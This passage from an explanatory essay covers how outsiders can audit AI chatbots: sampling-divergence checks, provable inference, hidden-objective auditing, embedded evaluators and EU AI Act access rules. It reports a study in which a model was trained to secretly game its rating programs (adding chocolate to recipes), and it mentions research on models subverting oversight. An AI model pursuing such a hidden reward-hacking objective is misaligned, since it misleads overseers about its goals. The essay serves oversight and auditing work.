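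Even if a company publishes its system prompt accurately, it may not use that prompt for every user. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable. According to the card, if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, Anthropic would silently degrade its behavior, for example by modifying the prompt or altering the model's internal calculations. An auditor whose questions didn't trigger the classifier would have seen nothing unusual. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens when a model runs as seriously as their published rules for its behavior.

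### Proving what the company ran

If a service runs an open model, outsiders can check its output token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) bases this check on how common serving software picks a token. The software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the calculation on a trusted copy of the model.

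If the copy picks token *a* and the service returned token *b*, the divergence is

δ = [score(*a*) + *T* × noise(*a*)] − [score(*b*) + *T* × noise(*b*)]

where *T* is the temperature and all the values come from the trusted copy. Suppose *T* is 1, "bread" has a score of 4.6 and noise of 0.9, and "cake" has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.2. The copy picks "bread", by 5.5 to 5.2. If the service returned "cake", the divergence is 0.3. Rounding differences between chips produce a few mismatches even when the service is honest, so the auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

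More than 98% of tokens usually matched exactly in such runs. The method detected models stored at 4-bit precision with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler form of compression took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one Qwen model, honest runs on different hardware varied so much that the standard score failed to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Karvonen and colleagues also show why an auditor shouldn't rely on average token probabilities alone. A provider running a compressed model could adjust the temperature until the average looked right, and a test based on that average then did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the compressed model after this adjustment.

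DiFR might also be a strong test of a candidate prompt, though its developers did not try this. The auditor's copy has to receive the same input as the service, so a missing or incorrect system prompt should increase the divergence between their outputs. For a chatbot built on a known open model, a near-perfect match over thousands of tokens would be far better evidence that the candidate prompt is correct than similar behavior would be.

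Outsiders can't use DiFR on a closed model because it requires the model's weights and a service that accepts or reveals sampling seeds. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

Cryptography offers a way to check a model without access to its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. By one estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite, an earlier system would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. That is too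 much for every conversation but perhaps practical for spot checks.

A proof like this could have settled whether Grok's website switched models in November 2025, when its ratings jumped and the API's did not. It wouldn't reveal a hidden prompt, but in principle a company could also commit to its prompt and, without publishing the text, prove that each answer used it. Outsiders would then know that the prompt had stayed the same, which is one of the assumptions a replay depends on.

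### Weights and training data

When the cause lies in training, an auditor needs different access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much that access helps. They trained a model to exploit supposed faults in the programs that rate replies during training. One supposed fault was that the programs gave higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

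All three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal calculations and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could have affected the result, and the game doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. But it suggests why behavioral testing alone is a weak way to discover a cause nobody has guessed. An auditor can easily notice chocolate in a savory recipe, but it is much harder to work out from the recipe that the model is aiming for a high score from a rating program.

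An auditor of the political chatbot may need less than this. If the company shared its prompt records and let the auditor rerun the app's system with one line of the prompt removed, the auditor would not need a surrogate, because a fall from 30% to 3% would show that the line mattered.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic gave some outsiders deeper access. Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious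 actors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Outside readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

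On 16 November, OpenAI announced four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert oversight. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models' internal calculations.

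The fourth partner, the nonprofit lab Transluce, has published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

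Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

For questions like this audit's, scope may matter more than depth. None of OpenAI's four partners has announced plans to examine ChatGPT's system prompt or its political slant. Timing also matters because a company can change a prompt the day after a six-week visit ends. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Investigating an incident that lasted 16 hours would still require dated prompt records.

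### The European Commission's powers

Companies chose to admit these evaluators, but the European Union can compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

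Article 92 covers models, but a system prompt is part of the product built on a model. Article 75 lets the Commission's AI Office supervise such products when the same company makes both, which seems to include Grok and ChatGPT. However, not every political slant violates the Act.

Journalists and researchers gain no right to see anything themselves, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But outsiders can give the Commission a reason to investigate. A surrogate audit is better suited to this than to proving a case, because an inspector with access to the real prompt can check the suspicion.

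### The case for keeping prompts secret

Companies have some good reasons not to publish their prompts. Secrecy protects proprietary work and safeguards, and it can help prevent attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, as Neumann and colleagues point out. For example, a company that published its rules for detecting requests about weapons could show people how to evade them.

This is a much weaker argument for hiding an instruction about a political subject. Secrecy is also unreliable, since users extracted both versions of ChatGPT's prompt during the flattery episode. xAI and Anthropic already publish prompts and still sell their products, so publication can't be commercially ruinous. Respondents in Neumann and colleagues' survey of 109 people overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, though a sample that small can't represent users in general.

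A company could publish most of its prompt, mark where it has removed security-sensitive lines, and show the full text to an inspector. It could also publish a hash of the full text. If the chatbot later misbehaved, the inspector could confirm that the text the company had handed over matched the hash, and outsiders would at least know when the prompt had changed.
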